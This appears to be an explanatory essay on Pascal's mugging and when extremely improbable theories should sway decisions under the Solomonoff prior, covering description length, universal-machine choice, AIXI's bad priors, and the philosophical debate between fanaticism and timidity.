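# When extremely improbable theories should affect a choice under the Solomonoff prior

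## The question and the terms needed to state it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. It concerns very small probabilities of very large benefits or harms. It is named after Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it prudent to wager on God. The numbers in Pascal's mugging are all finite, though some are far larger than anything in astronomy.

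Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, introduced the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars. If you refuse, he says, he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix (that is, from a larger world in which ours is a computer simulation) to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for huge numbers, explained below, and this one is vastly larger than the number of atoms in the known universe. You do not believe him, but you cannot quite rule out that he is telling the truth, and even a minute probability of so many deaths seems to outweigh five dollars. Yudkowsky would sooner have doubted his own grasp of rationality than paid, but he could not say what was wrong with paying.

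Most people would dismiss the mugger. Yudkowsky had in mind an artificial intelligence that calculates complexities and probabilities strictly and acts on the result, since nothing in such a program would halt the calculation when the answer looked silly. He left the problem open. The general question is whether a theory can be too improbable to matter, whatever would follow if it were true. To state this precisely, we need ways to count evidence, to weigh outcomes, and to assign probabilities to theories before any evidence comes in.

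### Evidence in bits

Call the probability of a theory before you take your observations into account its prior, and the probability afterwards its posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, most simply in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observations are if the theory is true than if it is false. Good evidence can multiply the odds by millions, so it is convenient to measure evidence in bits, using the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 is one bit, 4 is two bits, and 1,024 is ten bits, and the bits from independent pieces of evidence add.

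Yudkowsky returned to the problem in a longer 2013 essay, *Pascal's Muggle*, with an everyday example that takes about a minute to carry out. You flip a coin twenty times and write down the sequence. The prior odds against that exact sequence were about a million to one (2^20 is 1,048,576), so you need twenty bits of evidence to reach even odds that the coin produced it. If you make a mistake in one such record out of a thousand, and your mistakes favour no particular sequence, you are about a billion times more likely to have written this sequence if the coin produced it than if it did not. That is about 30 bits of evidence. Twenty of them offset the prior odds, and the other ten leave odds of 999 to 1 that your record is correct.

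Evidence that sounds strong can also be far too weak to make an improbable hypothesis likely. Another of Yudkowsky's essays, *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, imagines a lottery with 131,115,985 possible tickets and a box that always beeps at the winning combination, but also beeps at a losing one a quarter of the time. Each beep from an independent box provides two bits of evidence. A losing ticket makes ten boxes in a row beep only once in a million tries, but there are so many losing tickets that more than a hundred of them do so for every winner. Fourteen beeps bring the odds to 2 to 1 in the ticket's favour.

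### Expected utility

Beliefs do not settle what to do until we add how good or bad the outcomes are. Expected utility theory does this with a number for each outcome, its utility, and tells you to choose the act whose outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probabilities:

expected utility of an act = sum over possible states of (probability of the state × utility of the act's outcome in that state)

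The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and illustrates it with the choice of whether to add one more egg, which may be rotten, to an omelet. We can invent utilities of 3 for a large omelet, 2 for a small one and 0 for a ruined one. If the chance that the egg is rotten is r, adding it has an expected utility of 3(1 − r) and leaving it out has 2, so you should add it when r is below 1/3. If the large omelet is worth 9 instead, you should add the egg when r is below 7/9, which includes cases where the egg is more likely rotten than not.

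A large enough prize makes up for a low probability of winning it. Few people object to this in everyday choices, such as how to make an omelet. Each utility in the theory is a finite number, but utilities may be unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how large they can be. The mugger's argument depends on there being no limit.

### Description length and the Solomonoff prior

Bayes' rule specifies how to revise a prior, but not how to choose the first one. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a prior that covers every theory a computer could run and gives higher probability to theories with shorter descriptions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) approaches this prior through an everyday idea of simplicity. A string of a thousand random digits is as long as a string of a thousand 9s, but "one thousand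 9s in a row" describes the 9s completely in about two dozen characters, while the random digits have no complete description much shorter than themselves.

Length depends on the language, so we fix one. Choose a universal machine U, a computer that can run any program whatever, and measure every description as a program for U, in bits. The description length of an object x, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is then the length of the shortest program that produces it:

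K(x) = the smallest length(p) such that U(p) = x

A theory counts as an object of this sort, since a theory precise enough to test is a procedure for computing what you should expect to observe. The Solomonoff prior gives a theory h the weight

2^-K(h)

so that each extra bit of description halves the weight. There is a simple picture behind the formula. Feed the machine coin tosses instead of a program, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The chance that the tosses happen to spell out one particular program of L bits is 2^-L. A long program is a long run of luck.

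Rathmanner and Hutter present this prior as a compromise between Occam, who preferred the simplest theory, and Epicurus, who kept every theory consistent with the observations. The prior gives simple theories more weight, but it gives every computable theory some. One therefore cannot answer the mugger by giving his story a probability of zero, since a computer could in principle simulate it.

Nobody can calculate the prior. *An Intuitive Explanation of Solomonoff Induction* explains that doing so would require running every program, including some that run forever without our being able to prove that they will. The prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines can lengthen a description by at most the length of a program that translates between them, so the weights change by at most a constant factor, though that factor may be large. A statement that some theory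 takes exactly 332 bits therefore means little unless it names the machine. Arguments that depend on a few dozen bits deserve suspicion, but the difficulty that Yudkowsky found is not one of them.

### When a theory matters

The stakes of a theory h, for a choice between two acts such as paying the mugger and refusing him, are the difference in utility between the acts if h is true. The stakes can be zero even if h describes a universe with a googolplex of inhabitants, provided your five dollars can't help or hurt any of them.

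Let x stand for everything you have observed so far, and P(h|x) for the posterior of h given those observations. The difference in expected utility between the two acts is the sum, over all theories, of each theory's posterior times its stakes, counted as positive or negative according to which act it favours. So h can overturn a choice that other considerations would have settled only if its own term in the sum is about as large as theirs:

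P(h|x) × stakes of h ≥ stakes of ordinary considerations, roughly

We call a theory action-relevant if it meets this condition. In the mugging, the ordinary considerations are whatever else you would do with the five dollars. Each additional bit of improbability halves a theory's probability, so the stakes must double for the theory to keep its influence. A very improbable theory can therefore still affect the choice if its stakes are large enough.

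In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky works through two such races, with a mugger who offers to save lives where the earlier one threatened to end them. In the first, he promises to save a googol (10^100) lives. If his story takes 332 bits to describe, its probability is 2^-332, or about 10^-100, so the expected value is about one life. Each further bit halves that value. Five dollars spent elsewhere might do only a thousandth as much good as saving a life, but that raises the break-even length by only ten bits, to 342.

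A story's length in English is a poor guide to how many bits it takes to specify. Yudkowsky compares Thor with Maxwell's equations as an explanation of lightning. Thor is easier to mention, but a program that simulates a complete mind is far longer than one that computes electromagnetism. A program for the mugger's story likewise has to specify the laws of the higher universe and the state of mind that leads its inhabitant to ask strangers for small change. It is hard to believe that all this fits into 332 bits, which is about what a computer uses to store forty characters of plain text, and the mugger's word is too weak as evidence to make up much of the shortfall. The promise of a googol lives therefore fails the test, and we can keep our five dollars.

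Suppose next that the mugger promises to save a googolplex lives. A googolplex is 10 to the power of a googol, or 10^(10^100). To offset it, the description would have to be about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long, which is more than a hundred billion billion bits for every atom in the observable universe. But a program can specify a googolplex in a few characters, as we just did. Replacing the googol with a googolplex in a program that describes a mugger who saves a googol people adds only a handful of bits. If the new program takes, say, 10,020 bits, its weight is about 10^-3016. Multiplying that weight by a googolplex gives about 10^(10^100 − 3,016), so the penalty for complexity barely changes the exponent.

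Larger numbers can have programs that are even shorter relative to their size. In the up-arrow notation of the computer scientist Donald Knuth, one arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation: 3↑↑3 is 3↑(3↑3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat that operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, more than seven trillion layers high. The original mugger used four arrows. A very small program can compute any of these numbers, given enough time and memory, and the weight the Solomonoff prior gives a program depends only on its length, not on the time or memory it uses.

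The weight of a theory falls exponentially with its description length, while the stakes it can describe grow faster than any exponential. Some theories with tiny priors will therefore pass the test by an enormous margin, and longer theories may pass by more, so the sum that defines expected utility may not converge. This follows unless something besides description length also lowers the probability of these theories, such as a penalty proportional to the number of people they put in your power.

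### Bostrom's mugger

Many philosophers know a different version of the problem. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to persuade Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres. The mugger first offers money in return. When Pascal puts the chance that he will keep a promise at 1 in 1,000, the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents of the wallet. Pascal reasonably declines, because he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres and thinks him less likely to deliver the more he promises.

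The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can use magic to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has such powers at one in a quadrillion, and the chance that he also uses them to keep his promise, however large, at one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The wallet is worth one happy day, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18). Pascal would therefore give up one happy day for an expected 10^18 × 10^-16 = 100. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

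Yudkowsky replied in *Pascal's Muggle* that a promise of this size does not raise the difficulty he meant. A penalty of only about 60 bits offsets 10^18 days, and he was willing to put the probability that a random stranger has such powers below one in 10^18. If Pascal had put it at one in 10^20, he would have kept his wallet. Yudkowsky argued that it takes at least two exponentiations, a googolplex or more, to exceed a single-exponential penalty, and that nothing we could do with the roughly 10^80 atoms within range of our telescopes comes near that.

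This seems right about the credence, but Bostrom's Pascal also makes a second, more serious concession. He gives a single probability for any promise the mugger might make, even though he recognized earlier, when they were discussing livres, that larger promises are less credible. No credence above zero can then protect him, because the mugger can wait to hear it before choosing how much to promise. Anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior must concede nearly the same thing, because specifying a larger number need not take a noticeably longer program. Bostrom's story has the structure of the problem, but its figure is too small to show why a careful reasoner could not escape.

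### Three meanings of "tiny probability"

Discussions of these cases often confuse three different things. One is the chance that your own act makes a difference, which can be tiny even when nothing else is in doubt. When you vote in a national election, you are sure that there is an election and that somebody will win it, but the chance that your vote decides it may be one in ten million. If the better result is worth a hundred dollars to each of 300 million people, your vote is still worth 3,000 dollars in expectation. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a topic page on a discussion site for effective altruists, cites voting as a mundane argument that we do not ordinarily class as a mugging. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) uses a much smaller chance of the same kind. Its mugger, who wants a pint of beer, appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future and to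 the infinitesimal likelihood that an everyday act will alter it. In the test above, the theory may be close to certain, and this chance counts as part of its stakes, which are the size of the possible effect times the chance that your act brings it about.

In Yudkowsky's original example, the theory that the mugger is telling the truth still has a tiny posterior probability after you have heard him out. You have little doubt about what paying him would achieve if the theory were true.

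A tiny prior is much less alarming, because ordinary evidence can overcome it. Xu points out in *strong evidence is common* that the prior odds of a stranger being named Mark Xu are, generously, one to a million. Yet someone who hears him give his name would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that his driver's license agrees. Those two words supply about 24 bits of evidence. Similarly, the exact sequence of twenty coin flips is improbable before you look and nearly certain afterwards. Any theory detailed enough to reproduce a long record of observations, including the correct one, starts from a prior far smaller than either of these.

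## How little prior weight the theories that fit our observations have

The prior weight of a theory that fits your observations depends on the length of the record of those observations. Everything you have observed so far can be written as a single string of bits, x. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, suggests picturing x as the file that a video camera records as it moves about the world. For a person, x could be the signals in the optic nerve and the other sensory nerves. A program fits the record if its output begins with x, and the rest of its output is its prediction of what you will observe next.

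### The total weight of the programs that fit

Feeding coin tosses to a universal machine also gives us the total weight of all the programs that fit. Let the machine read its input from left to right, print as it goes, and never erase anything. The probability that its output begins with x is then

M(x) = sum of 2^-|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x

where |p| is the length of p in bits. The sum needs one refinement, which Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, spells out. It includes only minimal programs, those with no shorter opening segment that already makes the machine print x. Otherwise we would count the same program again every time someone added useless bits to its end.

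M(x) is the number that Bayes' rule divides by. A program that prints x gave the observations a probability of 1, and a program that prints something else gave them 0. So for a program that fits,

P(p|x) = 2^-|p| / M(x)

and every other program drops out. Many theories, including those of quantum physics, give the observations only a probability, P(x|h). For these, multiply the prior by that probability to get what we can call the theory's joint weight, and then divide by M(x) as before:

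P(h|x) = 2^-K(h) × P(x|h) / M(x)

M is not quite a probability distribution. Some programs print x and then run forever without printing another bit, so the weights of the record's two possible continuations, M(x0) and M(x1), can add up to less than M(x). Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish two readings of the missing weight, as the chance that the sequence ends or as a defect in the predictor. No algorithm can identify all the programs responsible, so we cannot simply remove them. Neth describes a common repair, which rescales the weights of the two continuations so that they add up to the weight of x. This does not change the ratio between them, and the arguments below depend on ratios.

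### A million bits

Suppose that x is 1,000,000 bits long, about the size of a small photograph. The simplest theory of x is that it is pure noise, with each bit a fair coin toss. This theory takes perhaps 10 bits to state and gives x a probability of 2^-1,000,000, so its joint weight is 2^-1,000,010.

Now take a law that is 1,000 bits long. It captures many regularities in the record but leaves 600,000 bits unexplained, so it gives x a probability of 2^-600,000. Its joint weight is

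2^-1,000 × 2^-600,000 = 2^-601,000, or about 10^-180,919

The prior of this law is about 10^-301, far below one in a googol, yet given x the law is 2^399,010 times as probable as pure noise. If these were the only two theories, M(x) would be almost exactly 2^-601,000, and the law's posterior would be about 1 − 10^-120,114.

The law is 990 bits longer than the noise theory, and it saves 400,000 bits in describing the data. If it saves 0.4 bits on each observation, the two theories have equal joint weight after 2,475 observations. In general, an extra k bits of theory raise the joint weight once they save more than k bits in describing the data. Hutter illustrates this with the binary expansion of pi. For a short stretch of digits, "fair coin tosses" is the better theory, because a program that computes pi is longer than the stretch. The program stays the same length as the digits continue,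 while the coin theory needs another bit to describe each one, so the program for pi eventually has the greater weight.

A law of 1,000 bits is short compared with known physics. Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics together with gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest such program might be a tenth as long. Even at that shorter length, 16,000 bits, the prior of known physics is about 10^-4,816. He offers these figures only as a rule of thumb, but even if the shortest program were only 1,600 bits, the prior would still be far below one in a googol.

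Suppose a rival theory in the example consists of the same law plus a 300-bit clause under which a vast benefit will follow if you hand a certain stranger five dollars tomorrow. We can call this a look-alike theory because it matches the ordinary theory's predictions for every observation so far and differs only about the future or things we don't observe. The clause improves none of the predictions made so far, so all 300 bits count against the rival theory.

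| Theory | Prior | Probability of the record | Joint weight | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 2^-10 | 2^-1,000,000 | 2^-1,000,010 | about 2^-399,010 |
| The law | 2^-1,000 | 2^-600,000 | 2^-601,000 | almost 1 |
| The law plus the promise | 2^-1,300 | 2^-600,000 | 2^-601,300 | about 2^-300 |

The look-alike's posterior is about 5 × 10^-91. It is therefore action-relevant only if its stakes exceed those of ordinary considerations by a factor of about 2 × 10^90. That is a very large factor, though a stranger who can say "googolplex" will have no trouble naming a larger one. (A 300-bit clause can take 2^300 forms, some of which attach the benefit to keeping the five dollars. Whether such rivals cancel is a separate question.)

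These posteriors assume that the table lists every theory with much weight, which nobody can check. We can approach M(x) from below by running more and more programs and adding the weight of each one that prints x, but we have no general way to know how much weight is still missing. A posterior that we calculate from the theories we know is therefore an upper bound. The odds between two known theories are unaffected, because M(x) cancels when we divide one posterior by the other.

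### What the observations change and what they leave alone

Every program that fits the record assigns it probability 1, so conditioning on the record multiplies the weight of each such program by the same factor, 1/M(x). In the example this factor is about 2^601,000, which can raise a theory from a prior of 10^-180,919 to near certainty. A tiny prior alone is therefore not enough to rule out a theory.

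The correct theory of the world also began with a tiny weight, and we accept it. That does not show that we should overlook the small weight of the mugger's story, as a defender of the mugger might argue. Conditioning raises the weights of the ordinary law and its look-alike by the same factor, so the look-alike still has 2^-300 of the law's weight after the millionth observation, as it did before the first. Ignoring every theory with a prior below one in a googol is the opposite mistake, because it would exclude the law as well. A threshold on posteriors at least avoids excluding the law.

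The cost of a minute prior is also surprisingly low when we measure it in predictions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives the relevant bound from the fact that a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. M can be written as a sum over probabilistic theories, each contributing its weight w(h) times the probability it gives the record, so

M(x) ≥ w(h) × P(x|h)

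A predictor's log loss is the sum, over the bits that occurred, of −log2 of the probability it gave each one. M gives any record at least w(h) times the probability that h gives it, so M's total loss exceeds h's by at most −log2 w(h), however long the record grows. For a law with weight 2^-1,000, the excess is at most 1,000 bits over the million observations and all later ones, the same as the loss from guessing 1,000 fair coin tosses.

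As Rathmanner and Hutter explain, no evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Statisticians run into this when they spread their prior smoothly over the possible proportions of black ravens, from 0 to 100 per cent. Any single proportion then has a probability of zero, including 100 per cent, so the probability that all ravens are black stays at zero even after a million black ravens in a row. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, counts the ability to confirm universal hypotheses of this kind among the advantages of the Solomonoff prior. The prior can confirm them because it gives them a nonzero probability, and the same feature obliges us to give the mugger's story some weight.

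### Programs and probabilistic laws

In the example, the law's prior was 2^-1,000, but we also described raising a theory from 2^-601,000. Both numbers are correct, and the difference between them causes much confusion about what "the prior of a theory" is.

The law leaves 600,000 bits open. To turn it into a deterministic program that prints x, we have to append a table with the value of each open bit, which makes the program 601,000 bits long. There are 2^600,000 possible tables, and each yields a program with a weight of 2^-601,000. Together they have a weight of

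2^600,000 × 2^-601,000 = 2^-1,000

which is the prior of the law. Only one of these programs prints x. So we can describe the same belief in two ways. We can hold a single law with a prior of 2^-1,000 and let the likelihood account for the 600,000 bits of luck, or we can hold an enormous family of programs, each with a prior of 2^-601,000, and let the observations eliminate all but one. The joint weight is the same either way.

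Leon Lang proves the general result in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. Feeding random code to a universal machine gives exactly the same M as drawing a probabilistic law h at random and then drawing a history from h. Each law's weight in the draw is the chance that random code begins with a description of it. If we use 2^-K(h) as the weight instead, the resulting distribution agrees with M up to a constant factor.

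One has to count the unexplained bits in the same place for every theory being compared. Suppose someone gives the look-alike theory its prior as a law, 2^-1,300, but gives ordinary physics its prior as a complete program, 2^-601,000. The mugger's story then appears to start 599,700 bits ahead, although on a consistent count it starts 300 bits behind.

New knowledge can change which bits we attribute to chance. Most physicists regard the outcomes of quantum measurements as truly random, and these outcomes add a huge number of bits to the likelihood term of any current theory. Hutter discusses the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal that a short program produces this apparent randomness. If someone found such a program, we would count only its length instead of all those bits. In the example, a 2,000-bit program that printed the entire record would have 2^599,000 times the joint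 weight of the law, which had looked certain until then.

### Locating the observer

A theory of the universe does not yet predict what you will see, since that also depends on where in the universe you are. Hutter makes the point with a universe that consists of the counting numbers, written one after another in binary:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 …

A very short program prints this string, which contains every finite pattern of bits, including a complete recording of our universe. If we judged theories of everything only by their length and by whether they contain what we observe, this program would rank above every theory in physics. But it is useless for prediction, because you would first have to specify your place in the string, and that takes about as many bits as writing out the recording.

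Hutter therefore counts the observer's location as part of the theory. With probabilistic laws included, the quantity to minimise is

length of the theory + length of the observer's description + |log2 P(observations)|

where the observer's description is a program that extracts the observations of one observer from the universe that the theory generates. Subtracting bits from one of these terms is no gain if they reappear in another. The same accounting applies to a theory on which every computable universe exists. A short program can run all other programs in turn, so the theory is simple to state, but to predict anything from it you must specify which of the universes is yours. This takes a program for that universe, which is the theory you hoped to avoid writing down. A multiverse therefore offers no way around the minute weights of detailed theories.

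Specifying a location within our own universe takes few bits. Hutter puts the number of stars that have ever existed at about 3 × 10^22, so identifying the Sun by its number in a list ordered by date of creation takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes another 3, and one person among seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, which multiplies the weight of a theory by about 4 × 10^-34. Hutter calls these penalties tiny compared with the differences in predictive power between cosmologies, and they are also far smaller than the gap of 399,010 bits in the million-bit example.

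In one case from the history of astronomy, specifying the observer's location did make a theory longer. A geocentric model describes the sky almost directly as an astronomer sees it, while a heliocentric model must also convert its planetary orbits into positions as seen from a moving Earth. Hutter argues that if both models predicted the tables of 1600 perfectly, the heliocentric one would be better only if its simpler laws saved more bits than the conversion added. The bits that a model gets wrong also count against it, and he concludes from this that the heliocentric model is better.

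If a law and a look-alike place you in the same position, specifying your location takes the same number of bits under both, so those bits cancel. They may not cancel if the rival theory fills the world with people. Picking one typical person out of a googolplex takes as many bits as it took earlier to offset a promise of a googolplex lives. But you may not be typical, and a short description such as "the person whom the mugger stops" could pick you out however many people there are. The case for a penalty that grows with the stakes depends largely on whether such descriptions are allowed to take few bits.

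### The choice of machine

Every figure so far assumes a particular universal machine. A constant limits the effect of switching machines, but Sterkenburg warns against taking comfort in it, because it depends on which two of the infinitely many machines we compare. For any given string, the ratio between the probabilities that two machines assign to it can be "literally anything".

Neth illustrates this problem with the example of ten zeros in a row. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones, so we expect another zero. But one can design a universal machine whose basic operations make the second program shorter, and on that machine the prior favours a switch. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour grue. A thing is grue if it is green and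 already observed, or blue and not yet observed. The green emeralds we have observed fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". To reject the grue hypothesis for being more complex, we need a reason to prefer a language in which it is more complex.

The look-alike theory resembles grue, and its 300-bit handicap is just as easy to manipulate. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that if you scale down any universal prior and give the freed weight to any single computable theory, the result is still a universal prior. So one could give 99 per cent of the weight to the look-alike, which is the law plus the promise, and share out the remaining 1 per cent as before. The look-alike would then start ahead of the ordinary law by a factor of about 99 × 2^1,000, and it would keep that lead through a million observations because the two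 theories give them all the same probability.

Leike and Hutter use the lemma to show how badly AIXI can behave with such a prior. AIXI is Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which weights all computable environments by a universal prior and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. A "dogmatic" prior gives a very high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from one chosen course of action leads to zero reward forever. The agent then follows that course as long as it expects more than a negligible reward from it, so it never discovers that the hypothesis is false. A bad enough prior can cause this without astronomical stakes, since all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

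Leike and Hutter's other example, the "indifference" prior, concerns an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps. The prior uses a machine that reads the first bits of every program as a mask that scrambles the agent's actions. All masks are equally likely, so every action leads to the same mixture of outcomes and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime.

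The obvious remedy is to insist on a natural machine. People have tried to define one, but Leike and Hutter see no answer in sight. Sterkenburg adds that arguing for one machine over the others looks very much like arguing for particular assumptions about the world, which a universal prior was meant to do without. This seems right, but it is a smaller problem for our question than it sounds, because we can still reject a machine that has the mugger's promise built into its basic operations. Such a machine assumes the conclusion, as would a prior that simply gave the promise a probability of 99 per cent. We can no longer claim, however, that the figure of 2^-300 is objective.

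Defenders of the Solomonoff prior usually reply that the choice of machine matters less as observations accumulate. Switching machines changes the weights by at most a constant factor, so any two of these priors agree on which events have probability zero. Neth applies a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. If two priors agree in this way, then with probability 1 the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate.

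This result has limits even for ordinary prediction. Neth points out that it guarantees nothing after any particular number of observed emeralds. Sterkenburg notes that for every pair of these priors, the predictions never converge on some sequences, although both priors give those sequences a total probability of zero.

For tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, convergence helps even less, because the theorem concerns differences between probabilities, while expected utility depends on their ratios. Suppose one prior now gives the promise a probability of 2^-300 and another gives it 2^-200. These differ by less than 10^-60, which is nearly perfect agreement by the theorem's measure. Yet the promise's expected value is 2^100 (about 10^30) times as large under the second prior, which could easily decide whether to pay. The theorem also doesn't apply to benefits that cannot be observed, since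 it compares probabilities only for things that could appear in the record. Two theories can agree on all possible observations and still differ in how many people live beyond them. Similarly, in Lang's analysis, his way of weighting laws and the more usual one based on Kolmogorov complexity yield the same M up to a constant factor, but the weights they give to individual laws can differ by more than any constant factor.

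Neth raises a further difficulty for the convergence reply, concerning its relation to another standard defence. The Solomonoff prior is uncomputable, so its defenders recommend computable approximations, for example by limiting how long each program may run. But every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Hilary Putnam's 1963 construction produces such a sequence by making each bit 1 if the prior gives 1 a probability below one half at that step, and 0 otherwise. An algorithm can generate this sequence because it can calculate the prior's probabilities. The prior never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so the probability it gives the whole infinite sequence is zero.

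Two approximations can have different blind spots of this sort. They then disagree on which events are impossible, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not apply. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that at least one of the two priors must then give a positive probability to their moving towards complete disagreement as they learn from the same evidence. His dilemma is that nobody can use the ideal priors, which do converge, and the approximations we can use may never do so. We could require all acceptable approximations to share the same blind spots, but that would exclude some computable sequences in advance, and the Solomonoff prior was attractive because it excluded none.

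Blind spots do not give us a new answer to the mugger. Any prior that a person or a machine could compute gives zero probability to some computable sequences, but Putnam's construction yields sequences that contradict a particular prior at every step, which has nothing to do with muggers or how much they promise. If an approximation gave the mugger's story a probability of zero, it would do so by accident, and the problem would return with a slightly different approximation.

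## The case that very improbable theories must count

Giving the mugger's story a positive probability doesn't by itself oblige you to act on it. It would under expected utility theory, but you could take the mugging as a reason to abandon that theory. The strongest case for counting very improbable theories therefore starts with trades that almost anyone would accept, without assuming expected utility theory.

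### From certainty to one in a googol

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that is good for ten years but works only with probability 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, and every swap looks like an excellent deal. The person accepts 50,000 of them and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

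The argument doesn't depend on these figures. Suppose that a large enough gain always makes up for a 1 per cent cut in probability. After n such trades the probability is 0.99^n, which falls to 10^-100 when n is about 22,900. About 20,700 trades are enough to reach 2^-300, the posterior of the look-alike theory in the million-bit example. If a tenfold gain is enough each time, the prize after 22,900 trades is about 10^22,900 times the first, which is far smaller than a googolplex.

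There are two premises. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, calls one of them Minimal Trade-Offs: there is some fixed proportion by which you can always cut the probability of a benefit and make up for it by enlarging the benefit. The proportion has to be fixed, because if each acceptable cut were smaller than the one before, the probability might never fall below one half. The other premise is transitivity, which says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Together they entail fanaticism, the view that for any modest sure good, some large enough good is better even at an arbitrarily small probability. (Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness.)

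We can also break a small probability down into large ones. In *On expected utility*, Carlsmith (2022) would rather toss a coin to save five lives on heads than save one for certain, and would rather toss a coin to save fifteen than save five for certain. He should then prefer two tosses, which save fifteen lives if both land heads, to saving one life for certain, because after a first heads he would trade the five lives for the second toss. Someone who rejects the second toss in advance but wants it after the first lands heads will pay to cancel it and then pay again to get it back.

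If you would always give up a sure number of lives for a coin toss that might save three times as many, then repeating the trade 300 times means you should give up one life for a 2^-300 chance, the probability of 300 heads in a row, of saving 3^300 lives, or about 10^143. Carlsmith considers it a red flag that such arguments lead to fanaticism, and this is one of his reasons for being interested in bounded utility functions.

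Ordinary risk aversion doesn't stop tiny probabilities of huge payoffs from dominating a choice. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, you adjust each probability with a function r before multiplying it by the utility. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a prize of utility u at probability p is then worth r(p) × u, which still has no upper limit if u has none. If r squares the probability, for example, 2^-300 counts as 2^-600. The mugger then has to offer a larger prize, but a googolplex is still far more than enough.

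Most people still find the conclusion absurd. Wilkinson doubts that their intuitions are reliable here, citing experiments on how people treat small risks. Jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with one of 1 in a million, and many respondents thought an operation with a 1 per cent chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. People who treat a 1 per cent chance as zero are poor judges of a probability of 10^-100. But the argument also relies on intuitions about the trades, and nobody can picture the difference between 10^20,000 and 10^20,001 years of life.

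### The cost of refusing

Anyone who wants to keep the sure thing must either reject transitivity or refuse at least one of the trades.

A familiar objection to rejecting transitivity is that intransitive preferences can lead someone to pay to trade in a circle. Carlsmith describes someone who pays a dollar to swap an apple for an orange, another to swap the orange for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. In the devil's case, if each ticket is better than the one before and the first is better than the last, there is no best ticket to stop at. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, but they accept that the problems with the other options could reasonably make someone more confident in rejecting it.

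They call the refusal to trade timidity. On a timid view, for any cut in probability, however small, there is some case in which no increase in the prize can make up for it. They show that this leads to strange judgements about unlikely prizes, even though it sounds tolerable when the original prize is enormous and nearly certain.

Suppose that a raffle gives you a 0.1 chance of activating a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives, and that on your timid view no number of lives saved with probability 0.099 would be better. The mechanism is then changed to save 10,000 lives, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves only 999. This looks like a clear improvement. Each later change multiplies the number saved when the mechanism works by ten and lowers the number saved when it malfunctions by one. After 1,000 changes, the mechanism saves 10^1,003 lives with probability 0.099 and nobody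 otherwise. On your view this is no better than the original, so at least one of the changes was not an improvement. For that change, the loss of one life would have to outweigh a tenfold gain that was 99 times as likely.

Timidity can also make your choice depend on people you cannot affect. Suppose n people will exist in another galaxy with probability p, whatever you do. You can either create n people with a tiny probability q, only in cases where the distant n do not exist, or create N people in exactly the cases where they do. Let N be a trillion times n, and p a trillion times q. The second option creates a trillion times as many people with a trillion times the probability, so it should be far better. But if we also count the distant people, the first option gives n people with probability p + q, while the second gives n + N people with probability p. Timidity implies that, for some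 such numbers, the second is no better. Wilkinson similarly objects that, on many views that reject fanaticism, you may have to find out how well the ancient Egyptians lived before you can decide which charity to support.

Wilkinson's other argument starts from a person who prefers saving 1,000 lives for certain to saving any number with some tiny probability ε. This person might still prefer some long shot at probability ε to saving one life for certain. If so, multiplying the numbers of lives in that choice by 1,000 reverses the preference, because the sure option now saves 1,000 lives, even though the probabilities are the same and the outcomes stand in the same proportions. If instead no long shot at ε beats any sure benefit, however small, then there must be two probabilities between ε and 1, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower one is better than the slightest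 benefit at the higher one.

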